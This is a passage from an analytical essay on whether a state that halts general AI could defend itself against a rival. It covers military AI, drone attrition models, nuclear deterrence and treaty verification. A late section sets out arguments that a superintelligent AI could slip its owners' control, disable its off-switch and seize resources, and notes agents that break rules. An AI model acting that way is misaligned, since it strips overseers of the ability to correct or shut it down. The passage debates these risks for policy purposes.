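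Some drones can also choose their own targets. No halt described so far would forbid this, but a separate treaty might. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes United Nations talks on weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. By the end of 2025, 42 states wanted to begin negotiating a new agreement, while others thought existing law was enough.

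Air combat is a harder test because an opponent manoeuvres in response. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a program from Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. But the program knew exactly where its opponent was, and it took head-on shots that safety rules forbid in training. DARPA then put similar AI into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA did not say who won. The tests show that narrow AI can fly a fighter in close combat, but not that it would win a war in which it had to find the enemy first.

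Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, is the main test of image analysis. It trained neural networks to find objects in drone video. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) records that US forces were soon using it to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), for Bloomberg, reports that soldiers recognised a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and below 30 per cent in snow.

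Maven was still valuable because it was fast. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven could work about as efficiently as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from exercises and also reflects twenty years of improvement in other equipment. Even so, a fairly inaccurate narrow system saved a lot of labour, because people could check its suggestions.

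That benefit disappears if nobody checks properly. In *+972 Magazine* in 2024, Yuval Abraham cited Israeli intelligence officers who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. They put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, which would mean up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

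Narrow systems also perform poorly in unfamiliar places. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A general model's broader training may reduce such errors, so a rival would gain most from having one in the first weeks of a war somewhere new, before the halting state had collected enough local images to retrain its own systems.

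### General models at headquarters

The Pentagon has adopted general models very quickly. Its AI portal had recorded almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on it in August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Much of the work is ordinary office work. For example, officials say they have used AI to generate reports for Congress, which it would be hard to argue helps win battles (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

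The US military has also used general models in combat operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Kiplinger's *Warfare Revolution* adds that US forces used AI in the campaign to screen incoming data and help identify targets. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the benefit came from Claude, because Maven also contains image recognition, maps and links to other military databases. The *Wall Street Journal*, relying on unnamed sources, reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

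The published figures mostly measure speed. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* reports that in NATO trials Maven took about a dozen seconds from detecting a target to being ready to fire. In a 2025 American exercise, officers approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds. Neither figure shows whether the targets were the right ones. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes an agent that is meant to go further but has not yet been shown to do so.

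Chinese claims are similar. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek's general model to generate military simulations. Reuters reported in 2025 that the researchers said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That speed would help commanders only if the scenarios were realistic. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* cites reports that China has tried DeepSeek's models in military hospitals and soldier training, where mistakes do less harm than in combat.

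Planning tools do not always have to be general. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment in 2025, several companies wrote software to recommend responses to a set of battle-management problems. The Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the options from the best software were valid, compared with 48 per cent of those from people, who took about 19 minutes. A halting state could build similar software for decisions it expects to face often, but it would have more trouble with a crisis nobody had planned for.

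US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that such systems change how a staff works as well as how fast. Officers used to collect reports, compare them and pass them up the hierarchy, and machines now do much more of that work. If this is right, a military gains most by reorganising its staff around the AI. A state that halted general AI could do that with models built before the halt, and could keep improving the data those models use.

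Armed forces can also change models fairly easily. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expected to finish the move within weeks. Easy switching helps a rival more than a halting state, because once a headquarters has connected its data to one general model, the rival can install a better one each year, while the halting state keeps running the same one.

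The rival could also share those models with other states. The Belfer Center notes that small states can now license military AI that they could not afford to build. A state that halted general AI might therefore have worse planning software than its weaker neighbours.

### RAND's four contests

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, examines four contests in warfare: whether large numbers beat better equipment, whether forces can hide from an enemy searching for them, whether headquarters or local units should make the decisions, and whether attackers or defenders do better in cyberspace. It concludes that the US military should use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", and most of that advice would also suit a state that halts general AI.

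For quantity against quality, they use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If A and B are the numbers of aircraft on each side, and each aircraft destroys enemies at rate a or b, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

In Lanchester's square law, side A wins if aA² > bB², where A and B are the sizes of the two forces and a and b are the fighting effectiveness of each side's units. The size of a force counts more than its quality because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

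ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives one of RAND's examples, in which 300 robotic fighters face 950 cheap drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

The drones could also cost less in total. Burdette and colleagues estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. A state that spent the same money on the robotic fighters could buy 4.7 times as many, enough under the square law to overcome a quality advantage of 22 to 1.

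A rival with better AI could make its fighters more lethal. If the fighters became 11 times as lethal as the drones instead of nine times, they would win, but the halting state could reverse the result by adding 50 drones. Burdette and colleagues think a ratio of nine to one, about the advantage Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 in 1945, is probably near the most that anyone can achieve against a capable enemy. That limit comes from wars between people with similar technology, so it may not hold against a rival whose AI is ten years ahead.

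The square law also assumes that every aircraft can attack every enemy. If the better fighters could fight the drones a few at a time, perhaps because they had longer-range missiles, numbers and quality would count equally. The comparison would then be 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and the fighters would win while losing about 105. General AI could therefore be more useful for planning the battle so that the drones arrived in small groups than for flying the fighters.

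The rival can buy cheap drones too. If both sides do, the one with more factories is likely to win, and the quality of the AI decides the outcome only when both produce drones at a similar rate.

Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help forces hide more than it helps their enemies find them. They describe "fog of war machines" that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. An earlier article in War on the Rocks suggested adding features of fake signals to genuine ones so that an enemy could not learn to tell the two apart.

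Suppose a state hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys, and its rival has 50 missiles that never miss. If the rival cannot tell launchers from decoys, it will destroy about five launchers. If its AI can rule out 90% of the decoys without ruling out any launchers, only 38 possible targets remain, and it can destroy all 20 launchers. A narrow system trained on the right images might do this as well as a general one.

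RAND's case for the hiders rests partly on the fact that combining reports from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But the rival doesn't need a perfect answer to every case, and AI often finds good answers to NP-hard problems in practice. The hiders can rely more on the fact that no AI can analyse information its sensors never collected, so well-built shelters and radio silence would remain useful even against a very intelligent enemy.

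Burdette and colleagues expect armed forces to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. Local units know things that headquarters does not, and headquarters cannot learn them when the radio link fails, however capable its AI is. CNAS (2021), an American defence research group, similarly argued that US forces should learn to fight well with poor information, since they were unlikely to regain their former information advantage. A halting state could train its forces the same way and jam its rival's links, so that the rival's best models received little information.

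Generality probably matters more here than RAND's argument implies. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out that a plan may look good for several steps and then fail. An army might seize an undefended bridge and discover six moves later that it has cut itself off from its fuel, a mistake that a planner looking six moves ahead would avoid but one looking five moves ahead would make. A rival whose AI could plan slightly further ahead could set traps that the halting state's AI would fail to foresee, so a small lead in planning might have a sudden and large effect.

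The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that AI can take over command. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he argues that machines can observe, predict and shoot, but people still have to judge what a war is for and what is worth risking. This is a good reason to keep human commanders, but both sides would have them, and the rival's commanders could set the goals and leave more of the planning to general agents.

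RAND expects AI to help cyber defenders by preventing flaws in new software, and a state that halts general AI could do much of this with models from before the halt.

### Could general AI design a decisive weapon?

Pruet and colleagues think general models may change the balance of power more than narrow ones, mainly because they could speed up science. They imagine that, from 2030, AI makes one branch of military research ten times faster. By 2040, that branch would have made as much progress as it otherwise would in a century, while ships and aircraft ordered before 2030 would still be entering service. Their examples of possible advances include coatings that absorb radar, new undersea sensors and better batteries for drones.

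AI is likely to speed up weapons research less than it speeds up mathematics, because weapons research involves far more physical testing. Engineers have to check that a new coating survives heat, rain and hard landings, and they have to test missiles in real flights as well as in simulators.

The atomic bomb is the clearest example of a new and decisive weapon, and designing it was a small part of the work. According to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material, accounted for about 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, accounted for about 4 per cent. Even if AI had designed the bomb for free in 1942, the United States would still have had to build the plants.

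Shortfalls in production and training can limit the use of an advanced weapon. Germany built about 1,400 Me 262 jet fighters but lacked the fuel, reliable engines and trained pilots to use most of them. Robots need no pilots, but states still have to manufacture them. The Pentagon announced in 2023 that its Replicator programme would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but according to press reports it had received hundreds by August 2025.

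A halting state would therefore probably have some warning of a new physical weapon, since test ranges and factories are hard to hide from satellites. It might use that time to copy the weapon or find a defence. The most dangerous advance from general AI may instead be better software for weapons that both sides already have, because it would come with much less warning. A rival that found a better way to resist jamming or recognise decoys could update all its drones overnight.

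The rival would also have far more research effort to draw on. Pruet and colleagues put American military research and testing at about $140 billion in 2025, and note that private American investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. A rival's armed forces would benefit from that private spending without paying for most of it. In a state that halted general AI, companies would have much less reason to spend on it, so the government would have to fund more military research itself.

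### Three American offsets

The United States has tried three times since the 1950s to offset an enemy's strength with a different strength. The first attempt was a response to the Soviet Union's advantage in troop numbers. In 1952 NATO set a target of 96 divisions, which its members decided they could not afford. President Eisenhower's "New Look" policy of 1953 relied on nuclear weapons instead, because they were much cheaper than a large army. The policy worked best while the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own, the American threat to answer a small attack with nuclear weapons became harder to believe.

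By the 1970s the Soviet bloc had about three times as many tanks as NATO. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, invested in sensors, guided weapons and stealth aircraft instead of trying to match that number. These systems all depended on American computer chips. In *Desert Storm and Deterrence* (1991), Perry credited the systems with much of the quick victory over Iraq.

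The results were less impressive than they first appeared. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, found that F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets with 41 to 60 per cent of their bombs, not the 80 per cent the Pentagon had reported. Iraq was also a much weaker opponent than the Soviet Union. But the strategy had clear strengths, because the Soviet Union could not easily copy American electronics and US forces had spent fifteen years learning to use the new weapons in realistic exercises.

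Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced the third attempt in 2014, with China and Russia in mind. It was to rely on robotics, AI, human-machine teams, lasers and very fast missiles. The Pentagon dropped the label within a few years but kept many of the projects. A major problem was that much of the technology came from private companies, and China had its own technology companies. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) raises the possibility that commercial development would spread military AI quickly and leave the first mover with only a brief advantage.

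These cases are only partly encouraging for a state that halts general AI. In the 1970s the United States used its lead in a general-purpose technology to make up for smaller numbers. A state that halted general AI would give up such a lead, or the chance of one, and would have to rely on numbers, which would put it closer to the Soviet position. The Soviet Union still deterred an invasion for decades, which is enough for a state that wants only to defend itself.

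An offset also needs a strength that the rival cannot soon acquire. Cheap drones alone would not be enough, because the rival could make them too. A coalition that included the United States and China would be better placed, because it would control most of the world's advanced chips and much of its manufacturing. If the United States halted alone and China became the rival, China would have the newer AI and most of the world's production of small drones. The United States would then need other advantages, such as its allies, submarines and the difficulty of crossing an ocean.

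### Military models under inspection

The halt's own rules could make it harder to offset a rival's advances. Under the MIRI draft, developers of a military model that took more than 10²² FLOP to train would have to show their code and data and get American and Chinese approval, just as they would for a civilian model. The draft's list of likely exceptions does not include defence.

Scher and colleagues try to protect secrets in their draft agreement. Staff would see the data under supervision, the system would log what they looked at, and inspectors could not take away storage devices. Sensitive sites could rely more on automatic checks and admit fewer foreigners. In the draft's notes, Scher and colleagues concede that armed forces may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but say that some would be necessary anyway.

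These protections leave a serious gap, because the technical staff could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China. An enemy with a copy of a targeting model could test thousands of decoys against it on a computer and build the ones that fooled it. Both China and the United States would have good reason to refuse to submit such a model.

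Much of the most useful military AI would fall outside these rules because it is small. A network that guides a drone is tens of thousands of times below the limit. Adapting a large model built before the halt might also stay below it. For example, if a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), training it on another 10 billion tokens, or tens of thousands of long books, would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A military could use this training to teach the model its procedures, maps and equipment without showing the material to outsiders.

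For a bigger project, a state could do most of the training on public data under inspection, then add the secret data in a final run below 10²² FLOP. This would work only if the agreement counted the final run separately from the earlier training. Inspectors would then know less about what the finished model could do, which would worry a government that suspected its rival of cheating. Negotiators would have to decide how much military secrecy they could allow while still being able to verify the halt.

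The rival would face none of these rules. It could train a large targeting model on every image its forces had collected, without letting anyone inspect it. A state that halted alone would at least avoid foreign inspection, since it could write its own rules and exempt its armed forces. But it would then have to convince its public that the exemption was not a way to restart general AI development.

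## Would nuclear deterrence make matching a rival unnecessary?

A rival could not safely invade a halting state that could destroy several of its cities in return, however good the rival's AI was. Nuclear strategists call this a second-strike capability. It requires that enough weapons survive a surprise attack, and enough orders get through, to do damage the attacker would not accept. A state with this capability does not need to match its rival's AI. It has to keep some of its weapons safe, and old or simple technology may be enough for that.

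In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would probably still protect a weaker state even if its rival had superintelligence. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about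 the outcome.

A simple formula shows what the rival would have to achieve. If a state has N warheads, a share s survives the first strike, and missile defences stop a share d of the survivors, then on average

warheads that arrive = N × s × (1 − d)

The table assumes 300 warheads and treats each one's fate as independent.

| Share that survives | Share stopped by defences | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
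|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 15 | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 50% | 3 | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.6 | 45% |

If a rival improved only its searching or only its defences, it would still be almost certain to lose a city. Improving both at once would reduce that risk much more, and a lead in general AI might let the rival do so. Even then, its leaders would face nearly even odds of a nuclear explosion at home.

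### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explain why in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen for submarines. Modern ones are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes, and could direct fleets of underwater drones. But the drones can operate only for a limited time, the ocean is enormous, and an attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time.

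Govind Pimpale is more optimistic about finding submarines. His paper *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) proposes adding satellites that shine lasers into the sea, which he says could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Water absorbs and scatters light, so the share that returns from depth D is at most about e^(−2kD), where k measures how murky the water is. In fairly clear ocean, k is around 0.03 per metre, so at most about 5 per cent of the light would return from 50 metres and about six millionths from 200 metres. AI can extract a weak signal from noise, but a submarine captain can weaken the signal much further by diving.

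Submarines can also release decoys that play recordings of their engines, or stay near home, where their own side's sensors protect them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. But for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

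Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, are easier to find because satellites can photograph them. A truck that leaves its last known position at speed v could be anywhere within an area of π(vt)² after time t. At 60 kilometres an hour, that area is about 2,800 square kilometres by the time a missile arrives half an hour later. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might take ten minutes, which cuts the area to about 310 square kilometres. AI helps the attacker by shortening the delay between taking a photograph and firing. The defender can drive the trucks twice as fast, which makes the area four times as large, or hide them in tunnels, put netting over roads and build dummy launchers.

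A narrow system can recognise a truck in a radar image or a propeller in a sonar recording, so a halting state could do this too. It could train such systems on its own launchers and submarines, learn what gives them away, and change it. The rival's general agents would be more useful for inventing new sensors or designing thousands of cheap satellites. Army Technology reports that a paper co-written by RAND's Edward Geist warned that better sensors could expose submarines and mobile missiles. He has since argued, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, that AI may make deception more effective, as Burdette and colleagues also expect.

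### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defences have less than half an hour to track hundreds of objects and destroy the dangerous ones. In space, there is no air to slow a light decoy, so it travels alongside the heavy warhead. Machine learning could help with the narrow task of telling them apart, as with the other narrow tasks above, but the attacker controls most of the evidence and could stage misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

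Pimpale thinks a lead in AI could make missile defenses affordable. His argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, which might make it practical to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

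His own figures make that forecast look optimistic. At two companies that launch rockets, research and administration account for roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. Pimpale also expects savings on components and production engineering, but even a tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's. His example of a reversed balance assumes a hundredfold saving, which brings the interceptor's price down to $100,000. The halting state could also use permitted AI to make its missiles cheaper.

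A state could avoid its rival's defences altogether. Missiles that manoeuvre are harder to intercept, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's country in advance. That would probably work, but it would be very dangerous in peacetime because a smuggled bomb could be found, stolen or set off by accident.

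### Interfering with command

A rival might prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and aircraft. Some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground that might survive a direct nuclear hit. Britain's submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if the government is gone. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the country's leaders.

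Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect these systems, and the hardest to assess. The rival's general agents would probably have their largest advantage in hacking. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network, but a nuclear command network would be isolated, closely watched and mostly secret. An attacker also could not test its software on that network without risking war. Fearon adds that a successful intrusion would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them.

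A halting state could defend its command network without better general AI by disconnecting more equipment, formally verifying the most important programs and encrypting its orders with one-time pads. False information would be harder to defend against. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack a warning system outright but thinks it could create delay or confusion, and a leader who no longer trusts the radar might launch too early or too late.

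The halting state might also make itself less safe by trying to protect its weapons. Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces may let junior officers launch missiles, or automate the decision. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that had watched its rival's AI improve for ten years might lose that confidence.

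### Would leaders trust the odds?

Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would work, mainly because it requires thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. For a plan with 1,000 essential steps to have a 90 per cent chance of working, each step could fail no more than about once in 9,500 attempts. An AI might calculate that its plan met this standard, but the president would have to believe it, and Lalwani doubts that a president would.

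She and Winter-Levy are more open than Fearon to the possibility of a temporary danger. If AI improves faster than states can adapt, a rival might for a time be able to find most of its enemy's weapons. Other states would have some warning of new satellites and interceptors, because they can see them, but they might have none of a sudden improvement in how AI analyses existing photographs and recordings. Nuclear experts also disagree about the value of a partly successful strike. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is of little use if the rest can still devastate the attacker, but American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as important.

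*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises two objections to Fearon's confidence. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. And if AI became far more intelligent than people, we might be no better at predicting its methods than gorillas are at predicting ours. Fearon questions the value of reasoning about abilities that nobody can define. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, since viruses were once hard to imagine too.

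Fearon largely accepts the first objection. He considers a planned attack unlikely and worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis. The second objection is harder to answer, because no list of known sensors and countermeasures can rule out an unknown one. But it is no reason to expect a breakthrough by any particular date, and a new idea would still have to be turned into working equipment. So I would trust a large, well-kept arsenal to hold up against a rival's AI for ten years much more than for fifty.

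### When a small lead becomes a large one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the first state to build AGI might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Competitors can also stay close by learning from the leader's published work, training their own models on its models' answers, stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres.

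A long halt removes the argument's main premise. Suppose the rival climbs five levels a year. A competitor that keeps developing AI six months behind it will always trail by two or three levels, while a state that has halted will be 15 levels behind after three years. Training on the rival's answers or building on a stolen model would restart the development that the halted state had given up. Only sabotage would clearly remain as a way to limit the rival's lead.

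Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a new kind of deterrence based on sabotage, in which each state expects others to disable any AI project that threatens them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible between the United States and China, because neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to attack. These objections are weaker when the rival is a small outsider with a few data centres, the kind a large coalition would most likely face.

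Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have another argument that holds up better if a state halts general AI. Military strength depends partly on having many weapons, which take time to build, so a leader might need to undermine nuclear deterrence before it could dominate anyone. A halting state that fell 15 levels behind would rely almost entirely on that deterrence. A coalition would be safer than a single state if several of its members had nuclear weapons. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that defence treaties may force an attacker to neutralise several arsenals at once.

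### What deterrence leaves open

A threat to destroy cities is believable when a country's survival is at stake, but not when a rival has hacked a bank or occupied an empty island. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to destroy bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. A rival could use general AI for many attacks of this size. The halting state would need conventional forces and secure networks to resist them.

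Economic pressure is similar. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. However, that independence has come with severe poverty for North Koreans, and voters in a democracy that had halted general AI might prefer to end the halt rather than endure similar hardship. The rival could also offer new medicines or cheap AI services in return for a series of concessions, none of them worth a nuclear crisis.

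Influence operations are even harder to deter, because the victim may not know who is responsible. Fearon expects AI to help individuals and small groups spread distrust, with or without government backing. A rival could use such a campaign to undermine the halt.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand these dangers, whoever reaches AGI first. They want a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A state that halts general AI could adopt much of this plan, although they do not propose slowing AI down.

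Many states that halted general AI would have no nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on an American promise to defend them, which has always been less certain than a state's commitment to defend itself. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Allies would have more reason to doubt that it would if a rival's AI made American retaliation less certain to succeed. If the United States were itself the rival, it could make its protection conditional on allies leaving the halt. Allies might then seek their own nuclear weapons, which would create new dangers and violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

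### Giving up germ weapons

The United States has already given up biological weapons and relied on nuclear deterrence instead. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological warfare and limited American research to defence, such as vaccines. He extended the ban to toxins three months later. The country had spent more than 25 years learning to make weapons from diseases such as anthrax and tularaemia, and trials over the Pacific had suggested that these weapons could infect people across very large areas.

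Jonathan B. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) explains why officials thought the United States could do without germ weapons when Nixon decided to give them up. The weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and poorer states might copy them as a cheap substitute for nuclear bombs. The United States could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The army destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 governments signed a treaty that banned the weapons worldwide but didn't provide for routine inspections.

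The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) describes a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and developed germs that resisted antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

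The programme brought the Soviet Union no visible advantage. It could not threaten anyone with a weapon it kept secret, and a large germ attack on the United States would still have risked nuclear retaliation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no clear doctrine for using the weapons. However, nobody tested them in a war, where they might have killed millions of people. The precedent therefore supports the view that nuclear deterrence can be enough, since the United States stayed secure for two decades without matching an enormous programme that it barely knew existed.

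General AI would be harder to give up than germ weapons were. Anthrax weapons did not help the Soviet economy grow or help Soviet scientists find American submarines. When the United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, it also kept the underlying science and went on to lead the world in biotechnology, whereas a halt would restrict research on general AI itself. A comparable sacrifice would have required Nixon to stop most progress in molecular biology while the Soviet Union continued. Above all, a rival's general AI might eventually weaken the nuclear forces a state would rely on instead, which germ weapons could not do.

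## Would a rival benefit from general AI it could not reliably control?

A rival could use general AI to find submarines or outgrow its neighbours only if the AI did what the rival wanted. Tegmark and Aguirre argue that AI much smarter than people would not obey, at least with the methods developers have now. If they are right, the rival would end up with no advantage for a state that had halted general AI to offset. But before losing control, the rival might have very powerful AI that still obeyed it.

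### How AI could absorb power

Tegmark calls the competition to build AGI a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he expects both sides to lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that people meaningfully control an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks such control over a superintelligence is practically unattainable. He compares the people in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of the company. In an eight-hour working day, that executive would have less than ten minutes to read reports and give orders, so the staff would make nearly every decision. Aguirre concludes that as AI becomes more autonomous, it gives its owner less power and absorbs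 more, and that the first country to build superintelligence would soon lose control of it, if it ever had control.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the economist Joshua Gans, turns a similar idea into a formal condition. Gans imagines a world in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. Let s be the owner's strength and s_A the AI's. Let R be the total resources of the owner and everyone who is no stronger, and x the amount that would best serve the AI's goal. By switching on the AI, the owner loses everything if

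s_A > s and x > R

An AI that exists to make paperclips would meet the second condition, because it could always use more metal. An off-switch might not help, since a clever enough AI would have a reason to disable it. Gans also finds that the AI might hold back from becoming stronger, because it might have to build another AI to do so, and that AI could then take its resources.

### The Manhattan Trap

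Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise racing without estimating how likely a loss of control is. They assume, as supporters of an American race to superintelligence do, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, other nuclear powers have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe for its builder too. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, which could end democracy at home.

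If those beliefs are right, a rival is also more likely to lose control of its AI. AI would give one state a decisive lead only if it improved too fast for competitors to respond, and that pace would leave engineers little time to adapt their safety methods to each stronger version. To benefit, a rival would have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and survive the upheaval at home. If it had an 80 per cent chance of each, and the three were independent, its chance of doing all three would be about 51 per cent.

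A halt weakens part of this argument, because a rival whose competitors had stopped could build a large lead slowly and test each new system carefully. The rival would still have to worry about sabotage, since slow progress would give other countries years to anticipate its lead. The danger to the rival's democracy would not protect halting states either, because a small group controlling the AI could threaten them as easily as an elected government could.

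Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. They illustrate it with these payoffs.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A thinks B will race with probability q, holding back is worth 10(1 − q) to A on average and racing is worth 2(1 − q) + q. With these numbers, A should hold back unless it is more than 89 per cent sure that B will race. This is a good argument for a rival to join the halt, but if the rival refuses, the halting state gets 0, the worst result in the table, and the rival gets 2.

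### Agents that mostly obey

Today's general agents make things up and sometimes break rules, but they are useful anyway. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. It published results in October and November 2026 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

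| Model | How often it guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
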